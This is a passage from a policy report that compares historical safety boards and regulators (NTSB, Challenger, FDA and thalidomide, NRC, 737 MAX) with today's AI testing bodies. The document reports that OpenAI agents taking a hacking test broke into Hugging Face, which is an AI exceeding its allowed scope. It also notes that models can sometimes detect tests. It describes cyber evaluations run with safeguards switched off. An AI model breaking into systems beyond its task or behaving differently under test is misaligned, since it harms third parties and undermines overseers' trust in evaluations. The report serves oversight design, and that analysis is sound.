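| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 38 |
| All transport department agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 197 |

Several figures for how often recipients follow NTSB recommendations could be quoted honestly, but they give very different impressions. The railway regulator took acceptable action on every recommendation that has been closed, but 38 others are still open. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism centre's analysis, which found that the regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. Recipients not listed in the table took acceptable action on 77 of the 82 recommendations that the NTSB closed. AVweb's *…And NTSB Struggles To Resolve Safety Issues* gives an older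 NTSB figure, a success rate of almost 82% on more than 12,100 recommendations since 1967.

The most prominent example of refused advice is about ADS-B, a system for tracking aircraft. ADS-B Out broadcasts an aircraft's position, while ADS-B In shows pilots where other aircraft are. The NTSB has recommended requiring ADS-B In since 2008. In 2010 the FAA ordered most aircraft to carry ADS-B Out by 2020 but didn't require ADS-B In, because performance standards were not yet mature and it couldn't estimate the cost, as The Air Current reports.

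On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB found many causes, including years of warning signs that the FAA had missed. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy told senators that the collision wouldn't have happened if the airliner had carried ADS-B In, which receives the locations of other aircraft (Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*). Senator Ted Cruz counted 17 earlier NTSB calls for aircraft to send their locations and receive those of others (Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz*).

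Victims' families lobbied Congress hard. On 7 December 2026, leading lawmakers announced a compromise bill that would require the equipment in crowded airspace (Associated Press, *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms to prevent another DC*, 2026). The deadline would be 2031 (Walsh, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*, 2026), 23 years after the NTSB first asked for the requirement.

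The FAA's position was more reasonable in 2010 than it looks now. A regulator has to consider what a rule would cost, and an investigator who doesn't bear the consequences of false alarms will probably recommend some things that aren't worth doing. A regulator that accepted every recommendation might therefore accept too many. But private pilots can now see nearby traffic on an iPad with a portable receiver, so the cost must be less uncertain than it was. A duty to respond would be more useful if the recipient had to review its reasons every few years.

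### Advisers who worked for the contractor

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. A freezing night was forecast, and they feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. They didn't want to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

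NASA managers on the conference call attacked the engineers' data, but one of them also said he wouldn't launch against the contractor's recommendation. This came very close to giving Thiokol a veto, so the pressure fell on it to change its advice. Its managers asked for a private break, during which a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then recommended launching, although their engineers still objected. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died.

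The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves to accommodate a major customer. The most senior officials responsible for the launch never heard about the engineers' original recommendation. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the call. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering testified that his side had felt it had to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove that it was ready to fly.

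When decision-makers always follow a body's advice, anyone who wants a different decision has a strong incentive to influence that advice, as the economics of capture suggests. An AI company's safety team could face the same pressure if executives have promised never to release a model without its approval. Before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers reversed their engineers' recommendation to delay. A rule requiring the original recommendation to go unedited to the board of directors would have helped those engineers more than better charts.

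### Advice that came after the experiment

By 2011, two research groups, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund the work. When the groups tried to publish, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers.

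The board's advice became public in December 2011. The board wanted the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the general conclusions but leave out details that could help someone repeat the experiments. It had no power over either journal, yet both held the papers back while the discussion continued. In January 2012 leading flu researchers also announced a voluntary pause in this kind of research, which lasted about a year.

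The advice was hard to follow because health officials and some scientists had good reasons to see the missing details, and nobody had a workable system for giving the details only to them. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured eventual publication in full. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised papers and new information. It supported full publication of the Wisconsin paper unanimously and of the Rotterdam paper by 12 votes to 6. Both appeared within three months.

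A good adviser should change their mind when they get new evidence, as the reactor committee did. But the NIH both funded the research and ran the board, and one dissenting member complained that the agenda and speakers for the March meeting had been chosen to produce that result. A board with a separate budget and staff could have reached the same conclusion and raised less suspicion.

Timing was probably the bigger weakness. The board first saw the work after the viruses had been made and the papers written, so it could only try to limit who learned the method. Under a government policy issued on the day the March meeting began, agencies had to look for such risks in research they were funding or planning to fund. This is another reason to start AI reviews before training.

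### An adversarial panel that overstated the threat

The advisers described so far mostly erred, if at all, by being too easy to ignore, but a group of outside experts in 1976 had the opposite problem. Conservative critics thought the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was underestimating the Soviet Union. The president's foreign intelligence advisory board pressed for a competing assessment, and George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed. Three outside panels, together known as Team B, got the same intelligence as the CIA's analysts and wrote their own reports on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives.

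The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and that the CIA had badly underestimated this. Some of the panel's reasoning was very hard to disprove. For example, it found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that such a system might exist anyway. It also projected that the Soviet Union would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. The actual number was 235.

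Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere critics are more useful than people assigned to play the critic, and Pipes's panel was sincere. But its members had been picked because they already thought the threat was greater than the CIA did, and the Senate's intelligence committee later criticised the panel for representing only one segment of opinion. Opposed advocates also need a neutral judge, and the panel's main audience was the advisory board that had asked for the exercise. The panel's alarming conclusions then leaked to the press, and the public couldn't check the secret evidence behind them.

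An AI safety body could make the same mistake if it treated every clean test result as a sign of concealment, because no evidence could then change its members' minds. Evaluators do have reason to be wary of clean results, since models can sometimes detect tests. A panel could guard against the mistake by writing down in advance which results would reassure it.

### What gave advice its force

Publicity in 1956 gave Anderson the evidence he needed to change the law. It did much less for ADS-B In, which the NTSB recommended openly for years with little result. The difference seems to be whether somebody with power of their own, such as a senator or a journal editor, is paying attention and has a reason to act.

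A duty to respond puts the reasons for a refusal on record, so others can check whether they still hold. The duty fails when the recipient stays silent, as the Energy Secretary did in 2026. A deadline with a consequence would fix this. For instance, an AI developer might have to postpone a release until it had answered a safety body's report. That would give the body a small power to delay releases, though the developer could end the delay at any time by replying in writing.

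Access and independence affect the quality of the advice. The DNFSB couldn't judge testers it wasn't able to review, and Thiokol's managers had a customer to please. But independence from a project doesn't make a panel balanced. Team B was independent of the analysts it criticised and had the same secret evidence, and it still got important things wrong.

These lessons come from a handful of American cases, most of them famous because something went wrong. Suppose an agency refuses 200 of a board's 1,000 recommendations, and two of the refusals lead to disasters. Anyone who starts from the disasters will find ignored advice both times and miss the 198 refusals that did no harm. If each refused recommendation would have cost $50 million to follow, following all 200 would have cost $10 billion, and the refusals were a mistake overall only if the disasters did more harm than that.

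The same bias hides the successes. Homendy writes in the NTSB report that her agency measures success by what doesn't happen, so its full impact is hard to quantify. If one of the 800 accepted recommendations prevented a crash, there was nothing to investigate, and probably nobody wrote a history of it.

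## When a body could block: medicines, nuclear power and aircraft

The US agencies that license medicines, nuclear reactors and aircraft have had the power to block them for decades. A regulator with a veto doesn't have to persuade anyone, but its staff still have to decide to use it. The histories of these agencies show that a veto's strength can change from one decade to the next even when the legal power stays the same.

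### How Frances Kelsey stopped thalidomide

In September 1960 the drug company Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Doctors in dozens of other countries could already prescribe it, according to the FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. It was one of the first applications Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician, received after joining the agency. She reviewed it with a chemist and another pharmacologist. The three worked in separate departments, and Kelsey admitted they were "not much of a team", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

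Under the 1938 law, Merrell could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA rejected it, and the grounds for rejection were limited. Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide was dangerous, but she could call the application incomplete, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* explains. She did so on 10 November, just as the 60 days ran out, in a letter that listed unfinished animal and human studies and a lack of evidence on long-term safety. The letter restarted the 60-day period without approving or rejecting the drug.

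Merrell kept sending more material, which Kelsey found inadequate. Early in 1961 she read a British doctor's report of nerve damage in patients taking the drug and asked for more proof of safety, including in pregnancy. The company's representatives complained to her superiors, badgered her by phone and called her complaints "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. In November 1961 thalidomide came off the market in Germany, after researchers there and in Australia linked it to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its American application four months later.

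Kelsey had therefore held up the drug for about 18 months with a power that lasted only 60 days, because the reviewer could decide when the 60 days began. Her insistence on better evidence delayed approval long enough for others to discover the birth defects in countries that had approved the drug.

Her veto also had a large gap, because it covered sales but not testing. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, a 1977 study of the debate over drug regulation, reports that Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets to 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients took them. Doctors reported that 624 of these patients were pregnant, and ten women who took the tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The law didn't require doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental. An AI law that covered only public release would leave a similar gap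 for models that developers use inside their own companies.

### What Congress changed in 1962

A drug bill was already before Congress, mainly because of complaints about high prices for drugs that didn't work. The near-disaster helped it pass. The new law required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to submit their plans for human tests, which the FDA could change or stop.

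The most important change for the veto was that a drug now needed the FDA's explicit approval. The law still gave the agency a deadline, but a company could no longer start selling a drug just because the agency had missed it. Kelsey had needed a loophole to keep thalidomide off the market, but her successors could block a drug by withholding approval.

It isn't clear that the new rules would have exposed thalidomide's dangers. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers, Kennedy and Edwards, who think they wouldn't have. Laboratories didn't commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defect, and a typical application covered too few patients. Their doubt about the tests is reasonable, but Kelsey stopped the drug without a test that revealed the defect. A demanding reviewer can be useful even when nobody knows what to look for, as long as the danger shows up somewhere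 else first.

The new requirements were expensive. Seidman reports that one company, Parke-Davis, submitted 27 pages for a drug in 1938, 430 pages for another in 1958, and about 72,000 pages in 167 volumes for an anaesthetic in 1968.

### Drugs that never arrived

The best-known attempt to measure what patients lost is the economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He counted drugs based on a chemical that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

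Peltzman estimated what would have happened without the new law by fitting a model to the years before it. The model predicted the number of new drugs from how many prescriptions people filled, how much they spent on doctors and how many new drugs were already available. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, and Peltzman attributed the entire shortfall from that number to the law. He estimated that the law hurt consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on drug purchases would. In the version Seidman describes, consumers saved about $100 million a year on useless drugs, lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and lost another $50 million to weaker competition.

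The 1973 paper leaves out safety, so it can't show whether the veto was worthwhile overall. Peltzman considered safety in a longer study, but Seidman calls that part highly speculative because nobody knew how many disasters the law had prevented.

FDA officials attacked the estimate at Senate hearings in 1973. They said the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model already allowed for. They also said the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years. Peltzman later replied that the agency's ranking was subjective and that an unpublished version of it showed a decline.

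Senator Gaylord Nelson, who ran the hearings, challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked. Peltzman refused, because he wasn't a pharmacologist and because, on his account, much of the loss was in drugs that companies had never developed. It is very hard to show that a veto was wrong to prevent a product that doesn't exist.

The pharmacologist William Wardell was more persuasive because he could name specific drugs. He compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the FDA's caution. FDA staff told Seidman that the agency had approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one very suspicious official could block them. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau retracted the agency's earlier claims that Americans weren't missing anything. But practolol, one of the two British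 heart drugs Peltzman had mentioned at the hearings, turned out to damage some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it in the mid-1970s.

Peltzman's method also attributes to the law the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list other possible causes of the decline, such as a shortage of promising research and greater caution among doctors after thalidomide. To separate the effects of these from those of regulation, they compared the United States with Britain, where rules were looser. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about threefold in Britain and sixfold in the United States. They estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug, accounting for more than a third of the total increase. Their estimate suggests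 that Peltzman's figure is too high but supports his view that the veto reduced innovation.

The FDA had political reasons to be cautious. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said the agency couldn't find one congressional hearing about its failure to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. A reviewer who approved a harmful drug might have to explain the decision on television, but the patients who would have benefited from a delayed drug usually didn't know it existed.

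### Deadlines and industry fees

Congress changed these incentives in 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees for the FDA's reviews, and the FDA agreed to work to deadlines. In 1997 Congress shortened the standard review to 10 months and kept the limit for priority drugs at six, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). Critics said the arrangement made the agency too dependent on the companies it regulated.

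A drug still couldn't go on the market without the FDA's approval, even if the agency missed its deadline, so its legal veto was as strong as before. But the agency now had to hurry. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether this affected safety by comparing drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with those it approved at other times. In March 2008 they reported that 14% of the drugs approved just before a deadline later received the FDA's strongest warning label or came off the market for safety reasons, compared with 3% of the others.

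The FDA found errors in the study's data. Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five warnings but said the agency's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the revised figures as 15% of 88 drugs approved near deadlines and 5% of 226 others. The 15% is roughly 13 drugs, compared with about four if the rate had been 5%.

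A gap that wide would rarely arise by chance, but it doesn't prove that haste caused the problems. The drugs still under review near the deadline may mostly be ones that are hard to judge, and those might be riskier however long the review takes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators also rush to approve drugs before informal dates such as the December holidays, and that the drugs approved in these surges have more adverse effects. This evidence is less open to the same objection, because drugs aren't obviously harder to judge when a holiday is near.

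Faster reviews also save lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to drugs under the 1992 law saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at most at about 56,000 years.

A single drug could overturn that result. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. A 2005 study led by the FDA scientist David Graham estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 40,000 people died and each lost 15 years, the loss would be 600,000 years of life, more than the gains that Philipson and colleagues found. Nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx without a deadline, so the whole loss can't be attributed to the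 1992 law. But an average over many approvals depends heavily on whether it includes the worst one, and the same would be true for AI.

### A panel's vote and the agency's decision

The FDA both holds a veto and takes advice, so it is a good place to compare the two. It can ask a panel of outside experts to vote on a drug, but it doesn't have to follow the vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 panel meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's eventual action matched 88% of the votes that could be compared with it.

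For new drugs, the agency departed from negative votes far more often than from positive ones:

| | Panel voted for approval | Panel voted against |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approved within one year | 85% | 12% |
| FDA approved by November 2022 | 97% | 33% |
| Median wait from vote to approval, if approved | 74 days | 700 days |

Most drugs that a panel opposed stayed off the market, and the rest usually arrived late. Some of these late approvals were probably sensible, because companies had time to produce new evidence, but the FDA rarely called the panel back to review it. Panels also voted to delay approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, until trial results arrived, and the FDA approved both before then.

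The 88% figure may overstate the panels' influence. Panels favoured 71% of the new drugs and the FDA eventually approved 78%, so the two would have agreed about 62% of the time even if the votes had no connection with the decisions. The agreement beyond that could mean that panels persuade the FDA, but Daval and colleagues point out that advisers may be predicting what the agency would have done anyway. The agency might also arrange panels to get the answer it wants.

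The FDA has room to choose who advises it. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* found that half of the participants in 88 meetings were temporary members. The FDA's decisions matched the temporary members' recommendations slightly more often than the permanent members', but the difference could easily be due to chance. The agency also decides when to consult its advisers, and the number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Advisers who meet only when invited can lose most of their influence if the invitations become rare, so an AI advisory body should be able to open a review by itself.

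In 2021 the FDA overruled a panel on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Two large trials had given conflicting results. When the agency asked in November 2020 whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, ten panel members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The following June the FDA approved the drug on grounds the panel hadn't voted on. The drug cleared protein deposits called amyloid from patients' brains, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to help them.

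Three panel members resigned in protest. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The panel's public vote couldn't stop the approval, but it probably made the decision much harder to defend to doctors and insurers. Medicare's restriction then had most of the effect of a veto.

Panels also help the FDA share the blame for hard decisions. In the 1970s an official described outside advice as "a means of widening the base of decision-making". The agency therefore has a reason to consult panels when it expects their support. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, interprets the FDA's reluctance to reconvene panels before controversial reversals as a way to avoid scrutiny.

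### Separating the promoter from the licenser

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission because it both promoted and licensed nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in January 1975, while another agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion.

American reactors became much more expensive over the next decade, and people in the industry often blame licensing. Delays do add to the cost. At 10% interest, a company that borrows $1 billion and waits ten years to sell any electricity owes $2.6 billion. But regulators were only one cause of the delays. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and some projects were badly managed. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, also led the NRC to require changes to plants already under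 construction.

In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They found that the cost of a reactor's containment building had more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. The recent reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, are another reason to doubt that licensing explains most of the problem. Their owners received a single licence to build and operate them, under a reform meant to prevent late refusals. The reactors still opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

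Congress and President Trump have since pushed the NRC to move faster. The 2024 ADVANCE Act cut fees for companies that apply to build advanced reactors and required the commission to revise its mission statement so that licensing doesn't unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and to enforce the deadlines by capping the fees it could collect. The order also called for the NRC to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners.

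Another order from May 2025 set up a programme in which the Department of Energy approves test reactors itself. The department also promotes nuclear power, so for those reactors the order partly reverses the separation of 1974. The programme may be a reasonable way to test small designs quickly, but it lets some reactors avoid the NRC's veto without Congress having to abolish that veto.

### A finished plant that never opened

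Suffolk County, New York, had an unintended veto over the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. The NRC would not license a plant until its owner had a tested plan for evacuating the people nearby. *Shoreham Nuclear Plant*, a White House memo (Roberts, 1986), explains that local officials normally take part in the tests, but Suffolk County refused. Its leaders had concluded that people could not evacuate safely because water surrounds Long Island on three sides and its roads are crowded on an ordinary day (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

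The owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, finished the plant in 1984. It was more than ten years late, and its cost had risen from $75 million to $5.5 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shoreham Gets OK to Operate at Full Power*. The owner loaded fuel and got permission to test the reactor at 5% of full power, but the dispute over evacuation continued. In late 1987 the NRC changed its rules so that a company could write its own plan and assume that local officials would help in a real emergency.

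This override succeeded legally. In April 1989 the commissioners voted 4–0 to license the plant at full power. But the company had already agreed to sell the plant to New York State for $1, in return for a decade of annual increases in electricity prices. The state then dismantled it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*, Shoreham took 22 years and never generated any electricity for customers.

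The county had a veto because the plan needed its cooperation, and that veto had no written standard, deadline or appeal. The refusal had a strong claim to legitimacy, since elected officials were acting for people who would have to escape an accident. But customers had to pay for a plant whose electricity they had never used, and local officials had no duty to weigh the benefits to anyone outside the area.

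Local opposition would have cost far less if it had come before construction. An AI regulator could likewise find out early whose cooperation a safety plan needs. If a developer's plan for containing a dangerous model depends on an electricity supplier or a cloud company, that company might later refuse to cooperate, whatever the regulator has decided.

### The 737 MAX: approval

The FAA can refuse to certify an airliner before it enters service and can ground it afterwards. It still approved the dangerous design of Boeing's 737 MAX, and took more than four months after the first crash to ground the plane.

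On 8 March 2017 the FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to the original 737's 1967 certificate. The new aircraft had software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. MCAS relied on only one of two external sensors, so a single faulty sensor could activate it.

That happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, worked out how to cut power to the controls that MCAS was moving, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention cutting the power. The next day a different crew had the same problem and counteracted the software more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157.

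The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the crashes on Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributes to regulatory capture. Democratic staff wrote the report, and it does not fully explain the crashes. Investigators also found maintenance problems, and photographs from the Lion Air mechanic showed a different aircraft. But a safe design has to tolerate poor maintenance.

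Boeing did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX itself. The FAA lets a manufacturer's employees check designs on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers and the company's staff know the aircraft better. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists conflicted representation among the investigation's main findings, along with production pressure and a culture of concealment. The employees who represented the FAA still worked for Boeing, which was competing with Airbus and wanted to avoid expensive new training for pilots.

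Dessein's case for delegation depends on the two sides having similar aims. Boeing and the FAA both wanted to avoid crashes, but they valued an extra month of checks differently. The FAA also relied on Boeing to explain what MCAS did, so although its officials had the legal power to refuse a certificate, they couldn't refuse it over a danger they didn't understand.

Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The House committee accepts that this may be true, and regards two crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulatory system was broken. Any veto that consists of checking a list of requirements carries this risk, because a company can meet each requirement without anybody judging the whole design.

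### The 737 MAX: grounding

After the first crash, the FAA had much more information. In November 2018 it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with a nose that kept moving down, but the order didn't mention MCAS. In December FAA staff estimated that the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. That is roughly one every three years, or about a 15% chance of a crash in any six months. The risk was lower at first because few of the aircraft were in service. The FAA let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software.

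China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX the day after the second crash, and European regulators followed a day later. The FAA said on 12 March that it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. On 13 March President Trump announced that the United States would ground it too, and the FAA cited new satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The FAA kept the MAX out of service for 20 months.

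The burden of proof seems to have contributed to the delay. Boeing had to show that the aircraft was safe before the FAA would certify it, but FAA officials wanted evidence that it was unsafe before they would ground it. They did not treat two similar crashes of a new model within five months as enough. They were also judging their own earlier approval. Grounding the aircraft meant immediate losses for Boeing and many airlines, while the benefit was preventing a crash that might not have happened anyway.

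The agency acted much faster in January 2024, when a panel blew off another version of the MAX in flight over Oregon. Nobody died, but the FAA grounded about 170 aircraft the next day. Its legal power to ground aircraft was essentially the same as in 2019, but officials had since seen how delay could damage the agency's reputation.

An AI emergency stop could have the same weakness if its standard of evidence is vague. The law could define in advance what triggers a temporary halt, such as two similar serious incidents within a fixed period. It could also give the decision to people who didn't approve the model.

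### When a veto changes but the law doesn't

In each of these agencies, the strength of the veto depended on arrangements that can look like administrative details. Take the earlier example in which 10 of 1,000 AI releases are dangerous, and review catches 8 of them but also blocks 99 safe ones. If reviewers can finish only 700 reviews before a deadline, the result depends on what happens to the other 300:

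| When time runs short | Dangerous releases held back, of 10 | Safe releases held back, of 990 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished reviews count as approvals | 5.6 | 69 |
| Unfinished reviews count as refusals | 8.6 | 366 |
| Reviewers rush all 1,000 and catch only 60% of dangerous ones | 6.0 | 99 |

The first row resembles drug law before 1962, and the second resembles it afterwards. The third describes what Carpenter and his colleagues feared had happened since 1992. More reviewers would improve all three, but they cost money, and the FDA came to rely on industry fees to pay for them.

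The audits in Gujarat that were paid for from a central fund suggest that fees don't necessarily corrupt reviewers. The fee a developer pays to have an AI model reviewed could similarly go into a common fund that doesn't shrink when a review takes longer. Under the 2025 order on nuclear licensing, by contrast, the NRC may lose income when a review overruns.

Speed can also affect whether people accept a veto. A regulator can lose the trust that makes others comply willingly if it blocks too much or approves too much. The FDA's delays gave its critics a strong argument in the 1970s, and Congress eventually responded with deadlines. The FAA lost authority for the opposite reason. Foreign regulators had usually followed its lead on American aircraft, but in March 2019 they grounded the MAX without waiting for it.

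It is hard to judge from the record which mistake is more common, because successful vetoes are as hard to see as successful advice. If the FAA had refused to certify MCAS in 2017, Boeing would have complained about the delay and nobody would have known that the refusal had prevented 346 deaths. Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide is famous because the drug was sold in Germany and Britain, so the public could compare babies born there with American babies. A company can release an AI model in most of the world on the same day, so if a regulator persuades it not to, there may be no other country where people can see what would have happened.

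## What advisory and testing bodies for AI have changed so far

The bodies that test frontier AI have less power than the American safety boards. The NTSB can't stop a flight, just as AI testers can't stop a release, but it has a legal right to the wreckage. AI testers usually see unreleased models and internal records only if the company agrees. Developers have fixed flaws in their safeguards that outside testers identified, but it is hard to find a case where a developer delayed a release because of such findings.

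### Five bodies and their access

| Body | Mandate | Access | Who can withdraw access |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) | Give governments a scientific understanding of the risks | Tests models before and after release, by agreement | The developer |
| CAISI, in the US Commerce Department | Test models and develop standards with industry | Voluntary agreements; open models, which anyone can download | The developer, except for open models |
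| International AI Safety Report | Summarise the research for governments | No special access | Nobody |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy | No special access | Nobody |
| METR, an American non-profit | Inform the public about AI's risks and capabilities | Whatever each company agrees to | The company |

The UK government set up UK AISI in 2023, and the institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in about two years. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, both sit inside government departments, so their governments can change their priorities. Companies can also refuse them access. In 2025 both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

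In a published evaluation from September 2025, CAISI judged models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. It didn't need DeepSeek's permission to test them, because anyone can download them. CAISI also retested Anthropic's Fable 5 during the dispute of June 2026.

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, came out in full in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates between them. The UN General Assembly created its AI panel in August 2025 and appointed 40 members the following February, over American objections. It limited the panel to non-military matters and asked for a first summary in time for a July 2026 meeting of governments. Companies cannot shut either group out, but neither group learns much that companies want to keep private. Unlike both, the EU's scientific panel can send formal alerts to a regulator.

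METR does the most detailed work inside companies. METR says it has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also helps UK AISI and the EU's AI Office. In 2025 and 2026 it published evaluations of several OpenAI models and reviews of Anthropic's reports on its own risks.

### A hacking test that agreed with the developer

UK AISI's hardest hacking test is Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build. Its earlier networks contained a weak path for models to find, but this one had no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers three OpenAI models, which the institute tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2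 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs that broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A real attack would probably be harder, because nobody was defending the network, a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, and members of the public can't simply switch the safeguards off. But the models are improving quickly. Earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete UK AISI's previous corporate test, a 32-step attack, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts (UK AISI). The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

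UK AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

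It is much less clear that the test changed anything at OpenAI. The company had already stepped up testing of its safeguards because, after its own early tests of an Astra model, it couldn't rule out the Critical level. In September it released GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations for defensive work only, and planned to open the more advanced functions in stages, according to ITmedia NEWS's *OpenAI、「GPT-6 Astra」を一部組織向けに公開 サイバー能力が初の「Critical」に* (2026). OpenAI based those restrictions on its own rating and imposed them almost three months before UK AISI published its results.

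The timetable for the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, left little time for outside advice. UK AISI had four days with the model before its release and finished testing on 13 November. OpenAI published the model's safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, so it had about four days between the end of testing and the launch. UK AISI published its findings on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

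UK AISI agreed with the rating OpenAI had already chosen, so the company had little to change. This case therefore doesn't show that OpenAI ignored the institute. A disagreement would test the institute's influence much better. If OpenAI had rated the model one level lower and UK AISI had disagreed on 13 November, the company would have had to choose between keeping its launch date and following the institute's advice.

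The finding was probably more useful to people who defend networks. The NCSC told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a UK government case study, cites the institute's evaluations of earlier models in describing how officials are testing frontier AI in cyber defence. This kind of advice can reduce the harm from a dangerous model even if its developer does nothing.

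### Six days inside OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that METR called for independent investigations, or at least independent reviews, of the most serious incidents of this type. OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to analyse what its agents had done (Fortune, 2026).

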